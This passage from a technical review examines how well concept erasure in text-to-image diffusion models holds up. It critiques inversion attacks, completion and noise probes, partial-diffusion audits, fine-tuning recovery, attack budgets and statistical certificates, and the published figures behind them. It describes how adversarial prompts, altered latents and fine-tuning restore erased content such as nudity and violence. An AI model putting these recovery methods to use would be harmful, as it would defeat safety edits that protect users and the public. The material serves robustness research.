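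Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning the embeddings raised the rate against ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%, although the attacker still did not use ESD's weights. The rate against Receler hardly changed. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise shifts the embedding's meaning, presumably away from the region that the erasure covers.

### Why an inverted latent can restore almost any picture

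Inverted latents with an empty prompt produce the highest rates in the benchmark, and Weng and colleagues call them the most severe vulnerability. However, the mathematics of the test suggests that these rates provide little information about what the erased models retain.

DDIM, the sampler used in the benchmark, adds no randomness after the starting latent. At each step, it estimates the clean latent and then combines this estimate with the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level:

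$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for a nearly clean latent and close to 0 for almost pure noise. Replacing $t-1$ with $t+1$ in the second formula runs the process backwards, from a picture to a noisy latent, which is called DDIM inversion. The attacker inverts a picture of the erased object and gives the resulting latent to the erased model as its starting point.

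A network that always predicts zero noise has learned nothing and can't generate anything, yet it would get the highest possible reproduction rate. Each inversion step would multiply the latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}/\bar\alpha_t}$, and the matching sampling step would divide it by the same number, so the picture would come back exactly.

With a real network, the cancellation is only approximate because the prediction changes slightly between neighbouring steps, but inverting and then sampling with the same network still roughly retraces the path, whether or not the network contains any knowledge of the object. An empty prompt also switches off the guidance because it makes the two predictions in the guidance formula identical. This would explain why all three defences score between 92.9% and 94.9% when the attacker inverts and samples with the erased model.

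UCE's 95.2% with latents from the original model probably has the same cause. UCE changes the response to the erased name but may leave the response to an empty prompt almost unchanged. If so, the original and erased models would follow nearly the same path. When Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, the rate rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD but fell from 95.2% to 78.1% for UCE. They suggest that the mismatch produces latents outside the region where the erased model suppresses the concept. That could explain ESD's rise but not UCE's fall.

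Prompts that name the object are a more informative test because they activate the erasure. With these prompts, the object appeared in 28.0% to 39.5% of images generated from the original model's latents, 13 to 16 percentage points more than with random starting noise. This increase better estimates how much the latent adds when the defence is working.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which uses cross-attention early in denoising to locate the part of the latent linked to the erased object and replaces that part with fresh noise. With an empty prompt and latents from the erased model, IRECE reduced the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The weights stayed the same, so more than half of the reproduced objects depended on information in the replaced part of the latent.

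Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, also use inversion to find starting latents from which erased models generate high-quality images of the erased concept. They conclude that information about the concept persists in the model. Such latents are weak evidence for that conclusion, because inversion can also find latents for pictures that the model never learned to generate. The evidence would be stronger if ordinary random sampling often produced latents that lead to the concept.

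### Avoidance, destruction and the probes that separate them

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, but the model can still generate the concept if guided to it another way. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely, so even a prompt that steers towards them produces something similar instead. Destruction-based removal also tends to damage related concepts.

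They tested this distinction with probes that don't depend on finding an adversarial prompt. For diffusion completion, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture. For the noise-based probe, they added extra random noise after every denoising step, which allows the latent to drift away from the path that the erased model would normally follow:

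$$\tilde z_{t-1}=\mathrm{step}_\theta(\tilde z_t)+\eta\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathrm{step}_\theta$ is the usual denoising step and $\eta$ sets the amount of added noise. They ran this probe several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the target concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts (higher means less damage).

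| Method | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

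UCE and both versions of ESD look like avoidance in every column of the results, and gradient ascent looks like destruction. STEREO resists the added noise, but it still completes the concept in about a fifth of images when the original model runs the first ten steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance and destruction overlap.

The completion results are more informative than the inverted latents because some models fail the task. All the erased models received pictures begun by the original model, yet the one edited by gradient ascent finished the concept in only 3.2% of cases after ten steps. Not every denoising network will therefore complete the concept from a half-finished picture, and UCE's 62.1% probably reflects something UCE left in the weights. The comparison is imperfect because gradient ascent may push the picture away from the concept rather than merely fail to complete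 it.

The noise-based probe gives the clearest evidence of any probe in the table. The attacker supplies only random noise and chooses among the results, without providing a picture, an optimised embedding or a half-finished latent. The probe still brought the concept back more often than UnlearnDiffAtk did for ESD-x (30.7% compared with 21.0%), ESD-u (27.7% and 16.6%) and RECE (13.0% and 7.2%). Part of the gain may come from selecting the best of several attempts, as with the random tokens in the UnlearnDiffAtk control.

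Changing the sampler also had a surprisingly large effect. Lu and colleagues report that deterministic DDIM produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, a common sampler that adds a normal amount of noise at each step, ESD-x produced them in 20.4% of images, UCE in 16.9% and ESD-u in 13.0%. Two papers could therefore report different results for the same defence, prompts and seeds if they used different samplers.

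Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise makes the probability of recovering the concept greater than zero. This is true but of little use for testing whether a model retains the concept. Gaussian noise can in principle push a latent anywhere, so the probability is also above zero for a model that never learned the concept. It is more useful to measure the recovery rate and compare it with the rate for such a model.

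In an inpainting attack, the erased model fills in a masked part of a picture that shows the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of pictures completed by the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those completed by erased models. However, it assessed the whole picture, so much of the score may come from the part that was already visible. CLIP similarity inside the mask avoids this problem. It was 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 for the task-vector model and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, still filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

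The final version of the study, which Lu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a probe based on classifier guidance. In this technique, a separate classifier judges the noisy latent at each step, and its gradient pushes the latent towards the target concept:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y\mid z_t).$$

The classifier estimates the probability $p(y\mid z_t)$ that the latent shows concept $y$, and $s$ sets the strength of its guidance. This guidance replaces the prompt's, which makes the probe well suited to detecting avoidance. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, and its guidance adds some of that knowledge at every step. The probe therefore also needs a comparison with a model that never learned the concept.

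### The partial-diffusion audit

Sharma and colleagues proposed a related audit in 2024, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, use it as their main evidence that robust defences leave concepts in the model. The audit has three steps:

1. The original model generates a reference picture of the concept.
2. The tester adds noise to the picture's latent, up to 60% of the way through the noise schedule.
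3. The erased model removes the noise, with an empty prompt.

Two scores then compare the result with the concept. The Concept Confidence Score is a classifier's confidence that the output still belongs to the original concept, so it should be close to 0 after a successful erasure. Deng and colleagues define the Concept Retrieval Score as the CLIP similarity between the output and the reference picture, so a high value should mean that the model has reconstructed the concept. However, they treat a high value as a sign that the concept is gone. Either the score they calculated differs from their description, for example because it measures dissimilarity, or they interpret it backwards.

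Deng and colleagues argue that many defences fail the audit because they edit the wrong part of the network, the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. These matrices contain only 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL, and editing them can break the link between text and concept without affecting the layers that generate the concept. Their defence, AVCE, searches for embeddings that could restore the concept, edits both the cross-attention and self-attention layers, and then fine-tunes the two alternately.

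The table shows some of their results for erasing ten objects at once from SDXL. The first column is the share of ordinary images in which a classifier still recognised the erased objects.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Concept Confidence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 77.8% | 84.7% | 88.3% | 92.2% | 0.85 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 81.3% | 0.69 |
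| STEREO | 72.2% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.4% | 0.62 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 0.18 |

Deng and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of robustness" for defences that block adversarial prompts but fail the audit. They present one such case, the erasure of golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results for ten objects erased at once don't demonstrate the illusion, because STEREO and AdvUnlearn had barely suppressed the objects. Models with these defences still generated them for about 70% of ordinary prompts, compared with 87.2% for the unedited model, so the audit only confirmed a failure that was already visible.

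AVCE's low score is also not fully independent evidence, because its fine-tuning uses losses inspired by the audit and so it should do well on this test. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that other probes may find traces the audit misses, and that they didn't test attacks adapted to AVCE or recovery by fine-tuning.

The audit's main weakness, however, is how much of the reference picture it gives to the model. A noisy latent is a mixture of the clean latent and random noise:

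$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.16 at 60%, so the clean latent has a weight of 0.40 and the noise a weight of 0.92. The noise is stronger, but it varies randomly from point to point, whereas large shapes and areas of colour extend over many points. A good denoising network can therefore recover much of the layout without identifying the object. At the noise level that Lu and colleagues reach after ten completion steps, the clean latent's weight is only about 0.19.

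Deng and colleagues average the scores over six guidance strengths, but this adds little because, with an empty prompt, the standard guidance formula gives the same prediction at every strength. The audit therefore needs to vary something else, such as the noise level. If an erased model reconstructs the concept even from very noisy latents, it must be supplying more of the picture itself.

### A control that never learned the concept

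A reconstruction rate only becomes meaningful next to the rate for a comparable model that never learned the concept. Suppose that a probe brings the concept back in a share $r_{\mathrm{erased}}$ of images from the erased model, $r_{\mathrm{original}}$ from the original and $r_{\mathrm{never}}$ from the control. A simple estimate of how much of the concept-specific ability has survived is

$$R=\frac{r_{\mathrm{erased}}-r_{\mathrm{never}}}{r_{\mathrm{original}}-r_{\mathrm{never}}} .$$

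With invented rates of 60% for the erased model and 90% for the original, $R$ is 63% if the control rate is 10%, so most of the ability remains. If the control rate is 55%, $R$ falls to 14%, because nearly all of the apparent recovery would have happened anyway. The published rates are usually $r_{\mathrm{erased}}$ alone. Weng and colleagues don't report such a control for M-ErasureBench, and Deng and colleagues don't report one for the audit or give the original model's audit scores.

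An exact control for Stable Diffusion would be expensive because it would mean retraining the model without any pictures of the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues showed with MNIST that the comparison is feasible on a small model, and researchers could extend it to inverted latents, completion and the audit.

A tester could also invent an object, fine-tune a large model on pictures of it and then erase the object from the model. The model from before the fine-tuning would be the control, because it never learned the object. However, a recently taught object may be stored differently from one learned in the original training, and it may be easier to remove.

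### Recovery by fine-tuning

Attackers who can change the weights have the most freedom to restore an erased concept. Weng and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025) as finding that fine-tuning an erased model on a few samples can revive the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) also tests whether small weight changes can undo an erasure. One of its two probes reverses gradient signals to restore the suppressed behaviour.

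When fine-tuning brings back an erased concept, it is hard to tell whether the model relearned the concept or had never lost it. Fine-tuning on pictures of dogs can teach the concept to a model that has never seen a dog, so the return of dogs doesn't prove that the erased model still had it. Recovery from only a few samples doesn't prove this either, since personalisation methods can teach a model a new concept from a handful of images.

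The speed of recovery is better evidence. A tester could fine-tune the erased model and a control never trained on the concept, using the same pictures and settings, and count the steps each needs before a detector finds the concept in half of its images. If the erased model needs 20 steps and the control needs 500, the erased model must have kept something useful. If both need about 500, fine-tuning has mostly taught the concept again. The erased model might take longer than the control if erasure had made the concept hard to produce.

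If an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on pictures that don't contain it, the model must have retained it in some form, because the pictures can't have taught it. This is also a safety risk, since someone adapting the model for an ordinary purpose could undo the erasure by accident. The tester has to check the pictures carefully, because a few unnoticed examples of the concept would undermine the conclusion.

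A failed recovery is also hard to interpret without a control. In TRuST, 30 steps of fine-tuning on nude images brought back little nudity, but 30 steps may be too few to teach nudity to any model. A more informative test would fine-tune both the erased model and a control until the control had learned the concept, and report the recovery rate for both at regular intervals. If the erased model never learned the concept faster than the control, that would be good evidence of removal, at least for the images and training settings tested.

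## Attack budgets and certified bounds

An attack budget is a limit on what the attacker may change or use, such as the 30 fine-tuning steps in the TRuST test. Every attack success rate depends on the budget. Researchers use the term for at least seven quantities, and a paper may set a loose limit on one and a tight limit on another.

| Budget | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tokens | How much of the prompt the attacker may add or rewrite | Three to five in UnlearnDiffAtk, 16 in one version of P4D |
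| Perturbation size | How far the attacker may move an embedding | 0.1 for each number in the embedding (RACE) |
| Optimisation steps | The length of one search | 3,000 in P4D |
| Restarts | The number of separate searches for each prompt | Three configurations of Ring-A-Bell |
| Queries | How often the attacker may try an input on the erased model | 100 to 10,000 in the certification paper |
| Images per prompt | How many pictures the tester makes from a finished prompt | Three in P4D's original test |
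| Computing time | The total work on a stated graphics card | 26 to 39 minutes per prompt for UnlearnDiffAtk |

The limits on tokens and perturbation size determine which inputs are allowed, so they apply even to an attacker with unlimited computing time. The other limits restrict how long the attacker can search those inputs or how many images they can generate. If an attack fails under a tight limit on steps, the search may have stopped too early.

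### Why equal steps are not equal cost

An attack step can involve anything from one run of a small text encoder to many runs of the denoising network. In the original tests, UnlearnDiffAtk's 40 iterations took about 30% longer than P4D's 3,000 steps, so one iteration took nearly a hundred times as long as one P4D step. Giving both attacks the same number of steps would therefore give UnlearnDiffAtk far more running time.

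In their certification paper, Mansi and colleagues timed three attacks on a single A100 graphics card. The last column gives each attack's time per step.

| Attack | Length of the search | Time | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 3,000 gradient steps | 114 minutes | 2.3 seconds |
| MMA-Diffusion | 200 steps | 40 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100 generations of 50 strings | 0.07 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

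They don't state whether these times cover one prompt or all the prompts for a concept, and each attack generated up to 500 prompts per concept. For P4D, 500 prompts in 114 minutes would mean under five milliseconds per step, too fast for a step that runs two denoising networks. The last column is therefore based on the assumption that each run produces one prompt, in which case 500 prompts would take P4D about 950 hours and Ring-A-Bell about 35 minutes.

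Tests that use the same attack can also have different budgets. Mansi and colleagues describe their Ring-A-Bell settings as standard, but 100 generations of 50 strings allow at most 5,000 candidates. The original Ring-A-Bell test used 3,000 generations of 200, or 600,000 candidates. A search with less than a hundredth of the original budget may well find weaker prompts, so the low success rates for Ring-A-Bell in the certification paper are poor evidence of robustness.

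### Perturbation size and steps in RACE

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, varied two budgets separately. Their defence, RACE, starts from an ESD model and trains it against an attack on the embedding. The attack adds a perturbation $u$ to the embedding $c$ of the concept's name and looks for the perturbation that best helps the model to denoise a picture of the concept:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+u,t)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad |u_i|\le b\ \text{ for every } i .$$

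The perturbation size is $b$. The attack works at a single denoising step $t$, so it takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. The table gives its success rates for three values of $b$.

| Target concept | 10 steps, 0.05 | 10 steps, 0.1 | 10 steps, 0.2 | 20 steps, 0.05 | 20 steps, 0.1 | 20 steps, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 88% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
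| Nudity | 94% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Violence | 96% | 98% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Illegal activity | 92% | 97% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Church | 70% | 86% | 90% | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Golf ball | 74% | 82% | 96% | 32% | 56% | 74% |
| Parachute | 60% | 68% | 88% | 56% | 76% | 90% |

These figures measure the strength of the training attack. Kim and colleagues used them to choose its settings, and they write that 0.2 slightly outperforms 0.1, which makes sense only if a higher rate is better. Which model they attacked is less clear. The rows are labelled RACE, but elsewhere in the paper they run this attack on ESD models before adversarial training. If the table also describes ESD models, it doesn't measure RACE's robustness. If it describes RACE models, they fail in 96% of nudity cases under the same attack settings used to train them, although UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded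 against RACE in only 47%.

Whichever model was tested, perturbation size mattered more than the number of steps. With 10 steps, raising the size from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the attack success rate for parachutes from 60% to 88%, while doubling the steps at 0.2 added only two percentage points. For nudity and violence, the rates were too close to 100% to show much effect.

Extra steps probably added so little because of the step size. Each step moves every number in the perturbation by a quarter of $b$, so eight steps are enough to go from one end of the allowed range to the other. Ten steps therefore let the attack reach the edge of the range in every coordinate, and further steps only refine the perturbation.

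The golf-ball row does not fit this account, because its rates fall sharply with more steps. Its three values for 10 steps match the church row's values for 20 steps, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

A paper also needs to state how it measures perturbation size. RACE limits the change to each number in the embedding separately, and a full prompt embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. If all of them change by 0.1, the embedding moves a Euclidean distance of about 24. A paper that limits the total distance to 0.1 would therefore test a far weaker attacker, despite reporting the same figure.

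### Many images from one prompt

The cheapest way to spend a budget is to generate more pictures. If a prompt shows the concept in a share $p$ of images, and the images are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ images shows it is

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a defence fails on 5% of images ($p=0.05$), a user who generates 20 images ($k=20$) has a probability of $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$ of at least one success. After 59 images, the probability exceeds 95%.

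The formula holds for any one prompt, but it overstates the result if you use the average rate for a whole test set. Suppose 5% of prompts always produce the concept and the rest never do. The average rate is still 5%, but generating more images per prompt would add no new successes. Real test sets with the same average rate fall between 5% and the 64%, depending on how much the risk varies between prompts.

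Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured this variation for nudity. For each of 200 prompts from the Six-CD benchmark, they generated one image with a fixed seed and 20 more with other seeds, then checked the images with the Open-NSFW2 detector. The last column of the table gives the share of the new images that showed nudity, counting only prompts that had passed with the fixed seed.

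| Model | Fixed seed | 20 other seeds | 20 other seeds, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The first two columns are close, so one seed per prompt gave a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate, but it was much less reliable for deciding which prompts were safe. The results were similar on newer generators. For Flux with the erasure method EraseAnything, the failure rate was 24% with the fixed seed and 25% over 20 other seeds.

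Komaei Koma and colleagues call the return of a concept under a new seed "probabilistic forgetting", and stress that it happened in up to 55% of generations. The 55% figure comes from Forget-Me-Not, which failed on 76% of prompts with the fixed seed and so had forgotten very little. The 7% for ESD is more typical of a defence that suppresses the concept reasonably well.

The ESD figures also show that images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. ESD passed 172 prompts with the fixed seed, and about 241 (7%) of the 3,440 new images from those prompts failed. The other 28 prompts must account for the remaining 269 of its 510 failures, or 48% of their new images. New images from prompts that failed with the fixed seed were about seven times as likely to fail as those from prompts that passed.

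If every prompt had ESD's average rate of 12.8%, about 94% of the prompts would fail at least once in 20 images. With rates of 48% and 7% for the two groups, the expected share is 80%, and any further variation within the groups would lower it. The number of prompts that actually failed at least once would give the true share, but the published totals don't include it.

A tester can obtain it for any number of images up to 20 without generating more pictures. If $c$ of a prompt's $n$ images show the concept, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes at least one is

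$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

Averaging this over the prompts gives a curve of success against images per prompt.

Even 20 clean images are limited evidence that a prompt is safe. At 95% confidence, the prompt could still produce the concept in up to 13.9% of images, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean images. Detector errors also add up across images. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images will flag at least one of 20 for about 18% of prompts, even when the defence never fails.

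Open-NSFW2 may instead have undercounted nudity here. Five annotators judged 20 images from each of 100 prompts and found nudity in 24.0% of ESD's images, nearly twice the detector's rate.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the dependence on seeds to the way erasure methods train. Most methods draw starting noise at random, so many updates use noise that would not have produced the concept anyway. Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates 20 candidates for each update, scores them with a detector and trains on the four with the highest scores. It reduced the failure rate over 20 seeds from 12.8% to 5.0% for ESD and from 12.3% to 1.5% for ACE, as measured by a detector not used in training.

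The change also helped against prompt attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD fell from 76.4% to 23.3%, and Ring-A-Bell's from 45.7% to 35.6%. Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, thus did better on the improved model than UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box one. A white-box attacker can also run Ring-A-Bell, so the 23.3% probably understates what such an attacker could achieve.

Step counts are as misleading for defences as for attacks. With Adaptive Noise Sampling, ACE needed 500 training steps instead of 2,000, but its training time rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes. Scoring 20 candidates added about 44 seconds to every step.

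### Success against the number of queries

To study the query budget, Mansi and colleagues erased sexual content from SD-Turbo with three methods. They attacked each resulting model with MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell at budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using five random seeds for each budget.

| Defence | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | Highest of the five seeds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
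| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

If the test had stopped at 100 queries, all three defences would have scored perfectly. The larger budget clearly separates ESD from the other two, though there were only five seeds and the results varied widely.

The paper doesn't define a query, which could be a generated image, a candidate prompt or an optimisation step. It also doesn't explain how the three attacks combine into one curve, or whether one successful query was enough to count the attack on a prompt as a success. These omissions make it hard to reproduce the percentages or compare them with other success rates.

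If one success is enough, the curve can't fall when a larger budget includes the smaller one, so only the speed of its rise is informative about the defence. The two values for UCE are consistent with a constant chance of about one in 10,000 per query, which gives roughly 1% after 100 queries and 65% after 10,000. An attack could produce this result without any improvement in how it selects prompts.

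Mansi and colleagues also point out that the spread between seeds widened as the budget grew. Some widening is inevitable, because seeds can't differ when they all score 0%, and a success rate varies most when it is near 50%.

A success rate holds only for the attack budget at which it was measured. Raising the budget without limit would not produce a better measure, because if every query has some chance of success, however small, the rate approaches 100% for any defence. A curve of success rate against budget, up to a budget that a real attacker could use, is more useful than the rate at the largest budget alone.

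### How the certificate works

Mansi and colleagues propose a statistical certificate as an alternative. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the erased model shows the concept, and a confidence level for that bound. The method draws inputs at random from a defined region and estimates how often they bring the concept back, rather than searching for the most damaging input.

The procedure has a text stage and an image stage. In the text stage, a logistic regression classifier learns to separate prompts about the concept from neutral ones. Its weights define a direction in embedding space, and the procedure moves each test prompt's embedding along that direction by a random distance. A second classifier checks whether the moved embedding still carries the concept. In the image stage, the erased model generates an image from each embedding that does, and a third classifier checks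 the image.

Let $A$ be the event that the moved embedding no longer carries the concept, and $T$ the event that the final image shows it. The law of total probability gives

$$P(T)=P(A)\,P(T\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(T\mid \text{not }A)\ \le\ P(A)+P(T\mid \text{not }A) .$$

The inequality replaces $P(T\mid A)$ and $P(\text{not }A)$ with 1, their largest possible value, so the certificate counts every failure in the text stage as if it had produced a forbidden image.

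Both terms on the right are unknown, so the procedure estimates them from samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be wrong. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and observed mean $\hat\mu$,

$$P(\mu\ge\hat\mu+m)\le e^{-2nm^2} .$$

To keep the probability of exceeding the margin $m$ below $\delta$, the tester therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2} .$$

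With $m=0.005$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is $6.908/0.00005$, or 138,156 samples. With $m=0.015$ and $\delta=0.004$, it is $5.521/0.00045$, or 12,270. Mansi and colleagues use the smaller margin for the text stage because a text embedding takes much less computation than an image. The classifiers' error rates must also be estimated, which brings the number of estimates to four.

In the worked example, the concept is violence and the model is the original SDXL-Turbo, before any erasure.

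| Estimate | Observed value | Margin | Chance of exceeding the margin | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the text stage | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Images that show the concept | 0.158 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
| Errors of the image classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |

The observed values add up to 0.697 and the margins to 0.040, so the bound is 0.737. The chances of exceeding a margin add up to 0.01, so the bound holds with 99% confidence. Under this certificate, the model generates violent images for at most 73.7% of inputs from this region.

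Images in which the classifier found violence account for only 0.158 of that total. Most of the bound comes from text-stage failures and classifier errors, so a high bound doesn't necessarily mean that a model leaks much.

Part of the looseness could be removed by defining $A$ as the event that the embedding classifier rejects the moved embedding, since the decomposition is valid for any event. It would then no longer matter whether the classifier is right, so its error rate and margin would drop out of the bound, which in the example would fall from 0.737 to 0.598. This definition would also repair a small gap in the proof, which defines the second term by whether the embedding truly carries the concept but estimates it from embeddings that the classifier has accepted.

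Mansi and colleagues report that the certificate takes 25 minutes per concept and conclude that it is faster than P4D and MMA-Diffusion. If the attack times refer to single prompts, the time saved over P4D is much larger than the comparison of 25 minutes with P4D's 114 suggests. Ring-A-Bell still takes little time, whether measured per prompt or per concept.

### What the certificate covers

The quantity in the paper's theorem is an average over a concept's neighbourhood, although the paper describes the bound as holding uniformly there. Suppose 1% of the neighbourhood always produces the concept and the rest never does. The true average probability is then 1%, so a low certified bound could be correct, yet an attacker who finds that 1% succeeds every time. Randomised smoothing, a certification method for image classifiers, offers a worst-case guarantee because it certifies a distance within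 which no change to the input can alter the result.

The region is also narrow, because it contains only points along one direction from each test prompt, in a space with 2,048 dimensions for SDXL-Turbo. It excludes most prompts that a user could type and includes many points that don't correspond to any such prompt. The certificate doesn't cover altered starting latents or fine-tuned weights.

The procedure draws its random distances near the point where the embedding classifier's label changes, so the moved embeddings contain the concept only weakly. This may be why the original SDXL-Turbo showed violence in only 15.8% of images in the worked example. An attacker would try to strengthen the concept, as Ring-A-Bell does, and such prompts could be much more damaging than borderline ones.

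Borderline inputs are also the hardest for a classifier to judge. The theorem requires each classifier's error rate on the moved embeddings and on the images made from them. An error rate measured mainly on clearer examples would be too low. Measuring it on borderline examples requires knowing whether an embedding between two meanings still carries the concept. The original prompt's label isn't enough to determine this, because moving the embedding may have removed the concept.

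### Many samples from 600 prompts

The 138,156 text samples come from only 600 test prompts per concept, or about 230 samples per prompt, and the 12,270 images work out to about 20 per prompt. Mansi and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, not different prompts, and every sample uses a fresh random distance. Each image also uses fresh starting noise.

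The argument is correct if the 600 prompts are the whole population of interest, in which case the certificate covers random movements around those prompts. Most readers will want to know about other prompts for the same concept, and samples that share a prompt are not independent for that purpose.

A cautious correction averages each prompt's samples and treats the average as a single observation. The worked example used 714 prompts, so $n=714$, and the margins of 0.005 rise to 0.070 and those of 0.015 rise to 0.062. The four margins then add up to 0.264 instead of 0.040, and the bound rises from 0.737 to 0.96, which makes it almost uninformative. For the original margins to hold for new prompts, the tester would need many thousands of different prompts.

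### Testing the bounds against attacks

Mansi and colleagues compared their bounds with attack success rates for 36 combinations of generator, erasure method and type of concept. In four of them, at least one attack had a higher success rate than the bound.

| Generator | Erasure method | Type of concept | Bound | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | MACE | Artistic style | 42.7% | 50.2% (P4D) |
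| SD-Turbo | MACE | Unsafe content | 21.9% | 25.0% (Ring-A-Bell) |
| SDXL-Turbo | MACE | Unsafe content | 32.5% | 36.9% (MMA-Diffusion) |
| SDXL-Turbo | CoGFD | Artistic style | 15.1% | 15.3% (MMA-Diffusion) |

These cases are consistent with the theorem, because attack prompts are not random draws from its region, but they show that attackers can exceed the bound. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the successful prompts were mostly meaningless strings, which they consider unrealistic. However, the standard attacks routinely produce such strings, and anyone can paste one into a text box.

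In the other 32 cases, the bound was higher than every attack success rate. The paper treats this as evidence that attacks miss a lot of leakage, but an upper bound can also be high because it is loose. For celebrities erased with SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the concept, the SD-Turbo bound is 65.2%, while attack success rates range from 7.4% to 13.3%. The gap could come from undiscovered leakage, text-stage failures or classifier errors, and the paper doesn't separate their contributions to the bound.

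Several of the published bounds also look too small to contain every term in the theorem. The margins alone add 0.040, yet the average bound for artistic styles erased from SD-Turbo with UCE is 0.051. That leaves 0.011 for text-stage failures, detected images and the errors of both classifiers. Mansi and colleagues report accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% for the SD-Turbo classifiers, so their errors should add about 0.127. With the margins included, a typical SD-Turbo bound should be at least 0.167, but five of the 18 are lower.

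The worked example allows a second check of the published figures. For violence on SDXL-Turbo, text-stage failures, classifier errors and margins add up to 0.579 before counting any image that shows the concept. Even if the bounds for hate and sexual content were zero, the average across the three categories would be at least 0.193, but the published average for Ablating Concepts on this generator is 0.168. The comparison isn't exact, because the image classifier's errors may differ for an erased model and the example used a slightly different number of prompts. Still, the most likely explanation is that the published figures leave out some or all of the error term, in which case they are not 99% bounds.

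Adding about 0.167 to every figure would raise the bound above the attack results in all four exceptional cases. It would also raise UCE's bound for artistic styles from 5% to about 22%, which would make the certificate look much less precise.

### A guarantee from assumptions

*Semantic Surgery* (2025) offers a guarantee that needs no sampling. This defence changes the prompt's embedding before generation. It estimates how strongly the concept is present, $\hat\rho$, and subtracts that amount of a concept direction $\Delta$:

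$$e'=e_{\mathrm{input}}-\hat\rho\,\Delta .$$

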